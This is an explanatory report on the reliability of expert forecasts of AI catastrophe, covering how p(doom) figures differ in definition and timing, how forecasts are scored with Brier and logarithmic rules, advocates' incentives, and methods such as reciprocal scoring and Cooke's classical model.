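# How reliable expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are, and what happens when advocates advise governments

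## Probabilities, calibration and the people who give them

A catastrophe probability is a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause human extinction or a comparable disaster by a given date. People informally call it "p(doom)". The term began as shorthand on an internet forum, apparently in 2009, and reached the newspapers in 2023, when some of the best-known AI researchers started to warn publicly about the risk. Scientists, company heads, investors and campaigners have since given their own estimates, and some of them also brief politicians or have held government posts. A government needs some idea of how reliable these estimates are before it acts on them or dismisses them.

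Estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe range from zero to 99.99%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives figures of 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher; around 20% from Elon Musk; and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. It also cites Yann LeCun, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks, who calls any guess a wild one but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) has a longer, second-hand list that puts LeCun below 0.01% and the investor Marc Andreessen at zero. In surveys of AI researchers, the median answer is about 5% or 10%, but individual answers range from almost zero to near certainty. The essayist Richard Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that outsiders have no consensus to rely on.

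Some of that spread is real disagreement. Some of it, though, comes from people answering different questions.

### One phrase, several questions

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population and recovery remains possible. They call it existential when humanity can never recover its potential, which covers extinction, permanent disempowerment and a dictatorship that nobody can remove. By these definitions, a war that kills three billion people may not be an existential catastrophe, but permanent disempowerment would be one even if nobody died.

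Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* summarises a ranking of doom scenarios by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who considers the most probable to be a slow unravelling of society through job losses, misinformation and political polarisation. He also warns that the world's remaining nuclear weapons, which AI might help to set off, could kill roughly half of humanity. Neither outcome is extinction, so someone who shared Walsh's view could honestly report a high p(doom) or a tiny one, depending on what they counted as doom.

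A forecast's date matters as much as its outcome, and it is easily misreported. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), supported him and gave a probability. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." That means by about 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" instead, although the article below it has the right wording, and Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, gives the deadline as 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only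 about 4% would fall before the end of 2030.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has also given estimates that are hard to compare because they cover different periods. In December 2024, he put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% within three decades, as the Hungarian daily Magyar Nemzet reported in *A mesterséges intelligencia a következő harminc évben kiirthatja az emberiséget*. In September 2026, he told the BBC that 10% within a single decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. At a constant yearly risk, 10% to 20% over thirty years is roughly 3% to 7% over ten, so the later estimate implies a higher risk, though he may well have already expected most of the danger to fall in the early years.

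Then there are the conditions. Hubinger does not fear the systems now on sale: Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he rates the risk from them as low. His worry, as Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'* records, is superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than any human, arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His number therefore has a second probability folded into it, the probability that such a system arrives in time. Write $C$ for catastrophe and $S$ for the arrival of superintelligence before the deadline:

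$$P(C) = P(S)\,P(C \mid S) + P(\text{not } S)\,P(C \mid \text{not } S)$$

In October 2026 Geoffrey Irving, an AI researcher who had worked at the British government's AI Security Institute, gave catastrophe a 50% chance if somebody creates superintelligence. His estimate may be compatible with Hubinger's "more than 10%", because Irving's is conditional. A person who thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of being created, and that catastrophe has a 50% chance if it is and almost no chance otherwise, would put the unconditional chance of catastrophe at about 10%.

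Forecasts can also depend on unstated assumptions about what governments will do. A commenter on Hanania's essay points out that some forecasters who give low probabilities surely assume that governments will ban or curb the technology. If so, citing their forecasts as a reason to leave AI alone would be a mistake, because they are counting on those limits. Likewise, a high forecast such as "70% if nothing changes" gives no reason to despair if something does change.

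A probability can also be either someone's own impression or a fuller judgment that accounts for other people's opinions. In 2024 Hinton gave both, putting the risk above 50% on his own view and at 10% to 20% after taking everything into account. Lists of p(doom) estimates rarely include such distinctions, and their compilers have even picked different figures from the several that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, published in 2023. Comparing two catastrophe probabilities requires first matching the outcome, date and conditions, which is impossible for many published figures because the speakers never stated them.

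### What sort of number it is

A more basic complaint about these probabilities is that no evidence supports them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Ezra Klein that Hinton's 10% to 20% is not based on science or research, and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it. The Bengali newspaper Ajker Patrika reported his remarks in an article on Hinton's interview with The Guardian. Huang has a commercial interest in AI, since Nvidia sells the hardware it runs on. But Shendruk, who does not sell chips, similarly argues that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific but has no data to support it.

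Hinton concedes most of this. Scribner quotes him telling CNN in August 2026 that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", and he said on the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate them. So the disagreement is about what a probability can mean when it isn't based on counting past cases.

Risk analysts treat two kinds of uncertainty differently, as Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*. The paper is about hiring software, but the point is general. Some uncertainty comes from randomness that no amount of study removes, and analysts can describe it with frequencies from a sample. Other uncertainty comes from not knowing enough about how the world works. For that, many analysts use a subjective probability, which describes how strongly an assessor believes something given what he or she knows.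 Wilson and colleagues suggest comparing it with familiar events. A belief of 25% is as strong as the belief that two coin flips will both come up heads. Hinton's 10% is a little weaker than the belief that three flips will all come up heads.

They also discuss showing how rough the number is by giving an interval, say 25% to 50%, instead of a single value, and by labelling the knowledge behind it strong, moderate or weak. The knowledge behind catastrophe probabilities would presumably be labelled weak. Grey and Segerie acknowledge that there is no standard method for producing these probabilities and no historical record to draw on, only theoretical argument and judgement about situations that have never occurred.

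Huang is right, then, that no body of data yields 10%, but that does not mean people can avoid relying on a subjective probability. Anyone who acts as though the risk were zero is relying on one too, and has no better data for it.

If "10%" isn't calculated from data and means only how sure a person is, two people can look at the same evidence and say 1% and 90% without either contradicting themselves. Consistency is therefore not enough to tell good probabilities from bad ones. The usual test is to compare many forecasts by the same person with what happened.

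### How to score a forecaster

The test requires resolved questions, meaning forecasting questions with known outcomes. The probability the forecaster gave to event $i$ is $p_i$, and the outcome $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance, about 20% of them happen. In symbols, if $\bar{o}_k$ is the share of events given probability $p_k$ that happened, calibration requires $\bar{o}_k \approx p_k$ for every probability the forecaster used. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast of 20% is neither calibrated nor uncalibrated.

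Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. One simple measure is the gap between two averages:

$$D = \text{average } p \text{ for events that happened} - \text{average } p \text{ for events that did not}$$

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both. For yes-or-no events it is the average squared gap between probability and outcome over $N$ forecasts, and lower is better:

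$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

A perfect forecaster scores 0. Someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually occurred. With the sign arranged so that lower is again better:

$$\text{Log} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[o_i \ln p_i + (1-o_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

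The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge at extreme probabilities, where many catastrophe forecasts lie. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it 1% and another gave it 0.01%. Their Brier penalties are almost the same, at 0.98 and just under 1.00, but their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2. A person who gave the event exactly zero gets an infinite logarithmic penalty, which no number of later successes can offset. The same is true of someone who gave 100% to an event that doesn't happen. Anyone who thinks the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters a great deal for policy should prefer the logarithmic score.

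Both are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. To see why the Brier score qualifies, take a person who believes $p$ and considers stating $q$. The penalty that this person should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $p(1-p)$ does not depend on what the person states. The term $(q-p)^2$ is smallest, at zero, when $q = p$, so any exaggeration or understatement raises the expected penalty. Not every penalty has this property. If the penalty were the plain gap $|q-o|$ instead of the squared gap, the expected penalty would be $p + q(1-2p)$. A person who believes 20% would then expect a penalty of 0.32 for saying so and 0.20 for saying zero. A tournament that used the plain gap would therefore reward entrants for rounding their forecasts to 0% or 100%.

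Four imaginary forecasters each give probabilities for the same 50 events, of which 10 happen. Ada says 20% every time, and Ben says 60% every time. Cleo says 80% for ten of the events, of which eight happen, and 5% for the other forty, of which two happen. Dora sorts the events into the same two groups as Cleo but says 90% for the first group and 30% for the second.

| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Calibrated? | Discrimination gap | Brier | Log |
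|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 20% for all 50 | Yes | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 60% for all 50 | No | 0 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Cleo | 80% for 10, 5% for 40 | Yes | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Dora | 90% for 10, 30% for 40 | No | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

Ada's penalty is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ for each of the ten events that happened and $0.2^2 = 0.04$ for each of the forty that didn't, which adds up to 8, or 0.16 per event. Ben's penalties are $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and $0.6^2 = 0.36$, which add up to 16, or 0.32 per event. Neither can tell one event from another, so their scores differ only because Ada is better calibrated. Her forecast matches the overall rate, while Ben's is three times too high.

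Cleo is calibrated, just as Ada is, but her score is less than half of Ada's. Eight of her ten confident calls came true (80%), as did two of her forty doubtful ones (5%). Unlike Ada, who knew only how many events would happen, Cleo knew something about which ones would. Calibration can therefore be fairly easy to achieve, because anyone who knows the base rate, meaning how often events of this kind occur, can be calibrated by giving that rate every time.

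Simple algebra makes the split exact. Group the forecasts by stated probability, with $n_k$ forecasts in group $k$ and an overall rate $\bar{o}$:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{o}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{o}_k-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{gain from sorting}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{difficulty}}$$

The difficulty term is 0.16 for all four. Ben's calibration error adds 0.16 to his score. Cleo's score falls by 0.09 because she sorts the events well. Dora sorts them equally well and gets the same reduction, but her probabilities are too high throughout, which adds back about 0.05.

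Dora overstates nearly everything, so a critic who checked only her calibration would dismiss her. Yet she beats Ada, and someone who learned to mark her numbers down would have a forecaster as good as Cleo. An alarmed AI expert may be in Dora's position, and so may a complacent one whose numbers all run too low. Or either may have a strong opinion about the general level of danger but, like Ben, no skill at telling one danger from another. We can't tell which is true from a single catastrophe probability.

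Many published forecasts would also be hard to score even if the outcome were known. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is a lower bound, compatible with both 11% and 95%. For Amodei's 10% to 25%, the Brier penalty could be anywhere between 0.01 and 0.06 if no catastrophe occurred.

### Expert, superforecaster, advocate, adviser

It helps to distinguish four kinds of people in these debates. A domain expert is chosen for knowledge of the subject, regardless of forecasting record. A superforecaster is chosen for high measured accuracy on earlier short-run forecasting questions, whether or not they know much about AI. An advocate publicly argues for a policy or cause, which in AI may be restraint or faster development. An adviser gives a government judgements it may act on, in a paid, appointed or informal role.

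Expertise, track record, public position and access to government are separate facts about a person, and one person can have all four. A professor of machine learning who did well in a forecasting tournament, signs open letters for a pause and sits on a ministry's panel would be an example. Hinton clearly has expertise, a public position and access to government. His prizes are evidence of his expertise. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he has joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. In a documentary quoted by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, in *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes a duty to use his reputation for the cause. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) records that he addressed a briefing for United States senators on 16 September 2026.

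People who earn credibility in one of these roles tend to be trusted in the others too. A Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is good evidence that the winner understands them, but little evidence about whether the things he calls 10% likely happen a tenth of the time. A superforecaster's record shows accuracy on questions that resolved within months or a few years, not an ability to judge whether researchers will learn to control a superintelligence.

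Advocacy raises a different worry, about motive. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* quotes Hinton's own account of why he uses figures: "The point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk." Nobody told of a 10% chance of a crash, he argues, would board the bus. For that purpose precision hardly matters, and another comment under Hanania's essay makes the case directly, that 2% and 17% call for much the same response. This seems fair for anyone choosing between those two numbers. It fails once LeCun's figure is on the table, because a one-in-ten-thousand risk might well justify a different policy. And a number that someone chooses in order to convey seriousness need not equal the number that he or she believes. (Hinton, to be fair, volunteers that his are guesses, which is an odd way to oversell them.)

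A small extension of the Brier formula shows how incentives can distort a stated probability. Suppose a speaker who believes the probability is $p$ incurs the Brier penalty but also gains $bq$ from stating $q$, because higher numbers bring attention, funding or a law that the speaker wants. The speaker then does best by stating $q = p + b/2$. If $b = 0.2$, a speaker who believes 10% would state 20%. If $b = -0.2$, because the speaker benefits from calm, the same belief would lead to a statement of zero. In public debate nobody imposes the Brier penalty, so only honesty and concern for reputation keep $q$ near $p$.

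We also can't always tell the sign of $b$ from a person's job. The Los Angeles Times reports a cynical view that the biggest AI laboratories talk up the danger to attract regulation that keeps smaller rivals out, even though a company selling AI would seem to benefit from public calm. The same article describes industry leaders who oppose restrictions, some with ties to the White House. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, told the newspaper that "We need to stop AI now". All of them may sincerely believe what they say. People who already think the danger is large are more likely to campaign against it, so a campaigner's high estimate could have led to the campaigning without being influenced by it.

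This leaves two separate questions: whether the probabilities are accurate, and whether the adviser's role changes them. An advocate can honestly report a belief that is badly wrong, while someone who shades a number for effect may land closer to the truth by luck. Researchers can measure accuracy by scoring forecasts, but to measure the effect of the role they need to compare what similar people say when they have and have not taken a side.

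## Can a probability of AI catastrophe be checked?

Scoring a forecaster means comparing forecasts with outcomes, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind these forecasts describe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should therefore not base policy on these estimates. They say nobody can tell a good estimate from a bad one, even when the difference between them matters enormously. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance that everybody dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. A government that accepted the 1% estimate might consider stopping AI development altogether.

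Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing public policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. They accept forecasting as an academic exercise or as a help to companies, and they don't claim that probabilities of unique events are meaningless. But they argue that officials who restrict what people may do owe those people an explanation, and a forecaster's number alone doesn't provide one. A forecaster could justify the number with similar past cases, a reliable model of the world, or a record of good judgement, but they think all of these fail for AI catastrophe.

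### Past cases

Most risk estimates come from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. A car insurer, for example, uses the accident rate among similar drivers. Political events are harder to classify, but Philip Tetlock, who has studied forecasting for decades, points out that Greece leaving the euro would have been unprecedented and could still count as a failed negotiation or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that none of these is evidence of whether anybody will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

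This part of their argument holds up well. If humanity has introduced $n$ technologies and none has wiped it out, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for such records, gives a $1/(n+2)$ chance that the next one will. Counting five technological revolutions gives 14%, while counting a thousand inventions gives 0.1%, and the historical record doesn't settle which to count. The record is also biased, because nobody would be here to include a technology that had killed everyone.

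The same problem weakens the popular argument for calm that people have always feared new machines and were always wrong. That argument also relies on a base rate, which depends just as heavily on which past cases are chosen.

### A model to deduce from

Astronomers can estimate the chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike even though no human has seen one. They have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can extrapolate to large ones. They can also use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how large an asteroid must be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would need by assuming that it must match the human brain, but that assumption is much less certain than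 orbital mechanics and has no bearing on loss of control.

A reader commenting on the essay points out another difference between asteroids and AI. Asteroids arrive whether or not people do anything, so an analyst can calculate the risk without human action and then ask how much a defence would reduce it. AI poses no risk without human action, and there is no clean case of AI development without safety work, because companies try to make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. The commenter concludes that the probabilities are useless. It seems safer to conclude only that forecasters must also state how much safety work they assume people will do.

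### A record of good judgement

Forecasters are left to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance of extinction by 2100. A quarter of the specialists gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on a graph. The philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that "predictions are all over the place because we are clueless".

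Disagreement on that scale proves that many of the forecasters are badly wrong, but not that all of them are. The critics seem to accept this. Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, and Narayanan and Kapoor would also favour them if they had to choose. Both preferences rest on the superforecasters' success with other questions, which Narayanan and Kapoor say does not carry over. They write that we would not believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. How far short-run accuracy carries over to long-run views is an empirical question, and this report presents evidence on it later.

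Narayanan and Kapoor also make a statistical argument that even a long record would not expose a forecaster who exaggerates rare dangers. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always states it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G says 1%. F is clearly better, yet they calculate that an examiner would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to have a 95% chance of seeing F ahead on the logarithmic score, and about a trillion on the Brier score.

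If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and G's floor is $\epsilon$, only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the events fall below it. The average gap between the two scores is then tiny, of order $\epsilon^2$ for the logarithmic score and $\epsilon^3$ for the Brier score. Luck moves individual scores far more than that. The number of forecasts needed to see a gap through the noise grows with one over the gap squared:

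$$N_{\text{log}} \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^4} = 10^8 \qquad N_{\text{Brier}} \sim \frac{1}{\epsilon^6} = 10^{12} \qquad (\epsilon = 0.01)$$

They conclude that systematic overestimation of this kind is "simply empirically undetectable".

But the huge numbers arise because F and G forecast different events, and most of the noise comes from one of them drawing luckier events than the other. If both forecast the same events, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability is above 1%, and that noise would cancel. By my simplest calculation, the test would then require roughly 100,000 forecasts under either scoring rule, of which only about 1,000 would concern events below 1%. An examiner who asked only about events below 1% would need about 1,000 forecasts in total.

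Large exaggerations become apparent even sooner. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events and the forecasts are well calibrated, the chance that none of the events happens is $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%.

About 300 resolved questions would be enough to catch a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. Catching one who says 0.01% would take about 30,000, which is infeasible. But nobody has even 300 resolved questions that resemble AI catastrophe, which is the reference-class problem again.

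Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages higher forecasts, because the penalty for forecasting zero is infinite if the event happens. They argue that an unsure forecaster will rationally pick the high end of the range. A footnote to their essay is more exact: under a proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the mean of the range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% does best by stating 5.05%. This is the probability the person actually holds, though it may look high next to a "typical" value of 1%.

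### Replies to the argument

Defenders of forecasting reply that declining to state a number leaves an implicit one in place. Suppose a ministry rejects a £1 billion programme that would halve the risk of a £10 trillion catastrophe. If it decided on costs and benefits alone, it has acted as though the probability were below

$$\frac{£1\text{ billion}}{0.5 \times £10\text{ trillion}} = 0.02\%$$

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that governments shouldn't decide on costs and benefits alone. They hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This is a serious principle, and it would explain the ministry's refusal without assuming that the ministry relied on an unstated probability. It is a much weaker objection to spending on research or emergency planning, which restricts nobody.

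The critics also use numbers. Lina Khan, when she chaired the United States Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this to show that people interpret the same figure very differently, but they add that 15% is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call techno-optimist, which puts their own threshold near 0.015%. Words like "negligible" and "unlikely" would hardly have been clearer, since their meanings vary at least as much from reader to reader.

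Another reply is that uncertainty does not favour low estimates. The first commenter under the essay asks how Narayanan and Kapoor can be so unsure about the risk yet confident that restricting AI development would probably increase it. The objection is fair, because if nobody can estimate the probability, nobody can say with much confidence which policies raise or lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor list several reasons why forecasters might overestimate the danger but set aside the reasons they might underestimate it, on the ground that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof. But who has to justify a policy has no bearing on whether the true risk is above or below the published estimates.

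Forecasters also argue that probabilities help track how a risk changes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd put the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion, when some commentators were still ruling one out. The rising figure was more useful than a set of conflicting articles. But this is only one success, and invasions, unlike an AI catastrophe, have many precedents.

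### The authors' position since 2024

Narayanan and Kapoor repeated the argument in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, writing that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations". But they softened it by adding a distinction. They call a risk "speculative" if it may really be zero and if research could show whether it is. An example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 early in 2025, before further measurements settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor also count catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts against its developers' intentions with disastrous results, as speculative.

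In 2024 they thought little evidence could move anyone's estimate in either direction. By 2025 they expected research to test the assumptions behind the danger, and they wanted governments to fund it, including joint projects between researchers who disagree. Such research might eventually help people improve the probability, but it gives them no way to score it now.

Their policy views have changed little. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than other measures, and prefers strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. It does not return to the probabilities. In an interview with Yascha Mounk the same year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan counted existential threats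 among the "valid things to worry about" but expected AI's large effects to take decades. *At a glance*, the index to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, still listed the 2024 essay as foundational in September 2026. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) announced a book for 2027, which may give a fuller statement.

### What ten quiet years would show

Years without an AI catastrophe would be only weak evidence that the pessimists were wrong.

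Take a forecaster who gives catastrophe a probability $P$ between the start of 2026 and the end of 2100, and assume that the risk is the same in each of those 75 years. The chance of getting through the first ten years safely is

$$(1-P)^{10/75}$$

A 10% forecast implies a 98.6% chance of a decade without catastrophe, and a 1% forecast implies a 99.87% chance. Both forecasters expected such a decade, so it is only weak evidence for one over the other. The usual measure of how strongly evidence favours one view over another is the likelihood ratio, which divides the probability of the evidence on one view by its probability on the other. Here it is about 1.013 in favour of the 1% forecast. An observer who began by thinking the two forecasters equally likely to be right would end the decade thinking the 1% forecaster 50.3% likely to be right.

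| Forecast by 2100 | Risk per year | Chance of ten quiet years | Likelihood ratio favouring the 1% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013% | 99.9% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.14% | 98.6% | 1.013 |
| 50% | 0.92% | 91.2% | 1.10 |
| 99% | 6.0% | 54.1% | 1.85 |

Waiting until 2100 helps only a little. Seventy-five years without a catastrophe would give a ratio of $0.99/0.90 = 1.1$, which would raise the same observer's confidence in the 1% forecast to about 52%. Humanity would have to survive for roughly 2,400 years at these yearly risks before the odds against the 10% forecast reached 20 to 1.

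Forecasts of near-certain doom at an early date are easier to refute. If one person gives a 95% chance of catastrophe by 2036 and another gives 1%, a decade without one favours the second forecast by almost 20 to 1. Many forecasters, however, do not assume that the risk is the same every year. Those who expect superintelligence only in the 2050s place most of the danger there, so a 2030s without catastrophe would tell us even less about their forecasts than the table shows. If superintelligence never arrives, we will learn nothing about how dangerous it would have been.

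Ordinary AI progress may not show which camp is right in the meantime, because the two camps make some of the same short-run predictions. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025), a joint text, describes where the two views agree about the near future. (*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply within a few years.) Both sides expected existing benchmarks to be close to exhausted by 2028 and AI systems to keep failing at some routine tasks through at least 2029.

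Extinction has a further peculiarity, in that nobody would be left to credit a correct forecast. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is $p$, states $q$, and will face a Brier penalty only if someone survives to impose it. The part of the expected penalty that would punish a low forecast disappears, leaving

$$(1-p)\,q^2$$

This is smallest at $q = 0$ whatever the forecaster believes, so the Brier score, which is proper for ordinary events, rewards a forecast of zero for extinction. Bets have the same defect unless the optimist pays first and the pessimist repays a larger sum later if the world still exists. Even then, a pessimist might accept just to get a loan. Forecasts of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could still be scored, because there would be survivors to do it.

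### Predicting other forecasters

Since researchers can't score these forecasts against the outcome in time, some score forecasters against each other. In reciprocal scoring, organisers recruit skilled forecasters, divide them into groups, and ask each person to predict another group's answer, such as its median probability of extinction by 2100. The organisers pay people according to how close they came, which they can do as soon as all the answers are in.

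The idea is that forecasters who can't communicate with the other group can best predict its answer by working carefully towards the correct one, since careful work should bring everybody closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the method has done well where researchers could check it. In tests that included the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from traditional scoring.

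They doubt that reciprocal scoring works for AI catastrophe, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters also have an easier guide now, because the 2022 tournament used the method and its organisers published the medians. A person who believes 10% but expects the other group to say 1% does best by saying 1%. If the other group does say 1%, answering 10% gives a squared error of $(0.10-0.01)^2 = 0.0081$. A narrower range of answers in later tournaments could therefore just mean that forecasters have read the earlier results. Reciprocal scoring measures how well people know the consensus among skilled forecasters, which may be wrong.

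The Bayesian truth serum, which the economist and psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, also uses other people's answers, but it aims at honesty. Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the other respondents will give each answer. The score has two parts. One rewards accurate predictions of the shares. The other rewards an answer that turns out to be more common than people collectively predicted:

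$$\text{score for answer } k = \ln\frac{\text{actual share giving } k}{\text{average predicted share giving } k}$$

The average is geometric. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is above 10%. If 40% say yes, but respondents predicted on average that 25% would, then "yes" scores $\ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47$ and "no" scores $\ln(0.60/0.75) = -0.22$.

This rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Someone who privately believes the risk is above 10% will usually expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group thinks, and so expect it to score well. Prelec showed that telling the truth is the best strategy if respondents share the same background assumptions, the sample is large, and everyone else tells the truth too.

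Encouraging sincere answers would be valuable in a survey of people with careers or causes at stake, but the truth serum does not penalize sincere mistakes. Prelec and two colleagues later used the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people give than respondents predict, as a guide to the truth itself. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes. Those who know that it is Harrisburg also know that most people will get it wrong, so "no" is more popular than predicted. The method needs a minority with real knowledge. Each side in the argument over AI believes that it is that minority, and the scoring formula cannot show which is right.

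### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who spent many years at Delft University of Technology, developed a method for comparing experts' estimates with reality. Risk analysts call it the classical model and have used it for hazards such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. The analyst mixes the questions of interest with seed questions from the same field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or will soon learn them, but the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives three values, which the expert thinks the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

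Those three values divide the possibilities into four ranges. For a calibrated expert, over many seed questions, about 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest range, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored. With 20 seed questions, an expert scores about 0.62 if 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall in the four ranges. An overconfident expert with 5 in each range scores about 0.0001.

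The analyst also measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, because anyone can be calibrated by giving very wide ones. The analyst then multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight in the combined forecast, and gives no weight to experts with very poor calibration. The overconfident expert above would get almost no weight, regardless of reputation.

Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications of the model in 2017. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of them when they scored the combined forecasts on the same seed questions used to set the weights. Reusing the questions favors performance weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weighting then did better in 26 of the 33, on an index that combines calibration with the narrowness of the forecast ranges. It was slightly less well calibrated than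 equal weighting, but scored better overall because its ranges were much narrower.

This validation record is better than that of any other method here, although one of the reviewers invented the model. The model's weakness for AI catastrophe is that experts' answers to the seed questions would not show how well they judge whether humans can control a superintelligence. An analyst could ask about next year's benchmark scores, the cost of training a system or the number of reported accidents. Good answers would show that an expert knows the field and recognises the limits of that knowledge, and terrible answers would be a reason to discount the expert's confidence.

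### Questions that resolve sooner

People who give very different probabilities of catastrophe may agree about which events would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, tried to find such events. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each person how likely AI was to reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They then asked for earlier events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate.

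The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems will have seriously restricted people's rights in some country, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or didn't happen.

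These answers have to be consistent with each other, just as a forecast that depends on superintelligence has to be consistent with an unconditional one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, gives a warning event a 10% chance, and would raise the forecast to 5% if the event happened. The forecast must then fall to about 0.56% if the event doesn't happen, so that the weighted average is still 1%. A question is informative if its answer is likely to change the forecast a lot, so asking about a shocking event that almost certainly won't happen has little value.

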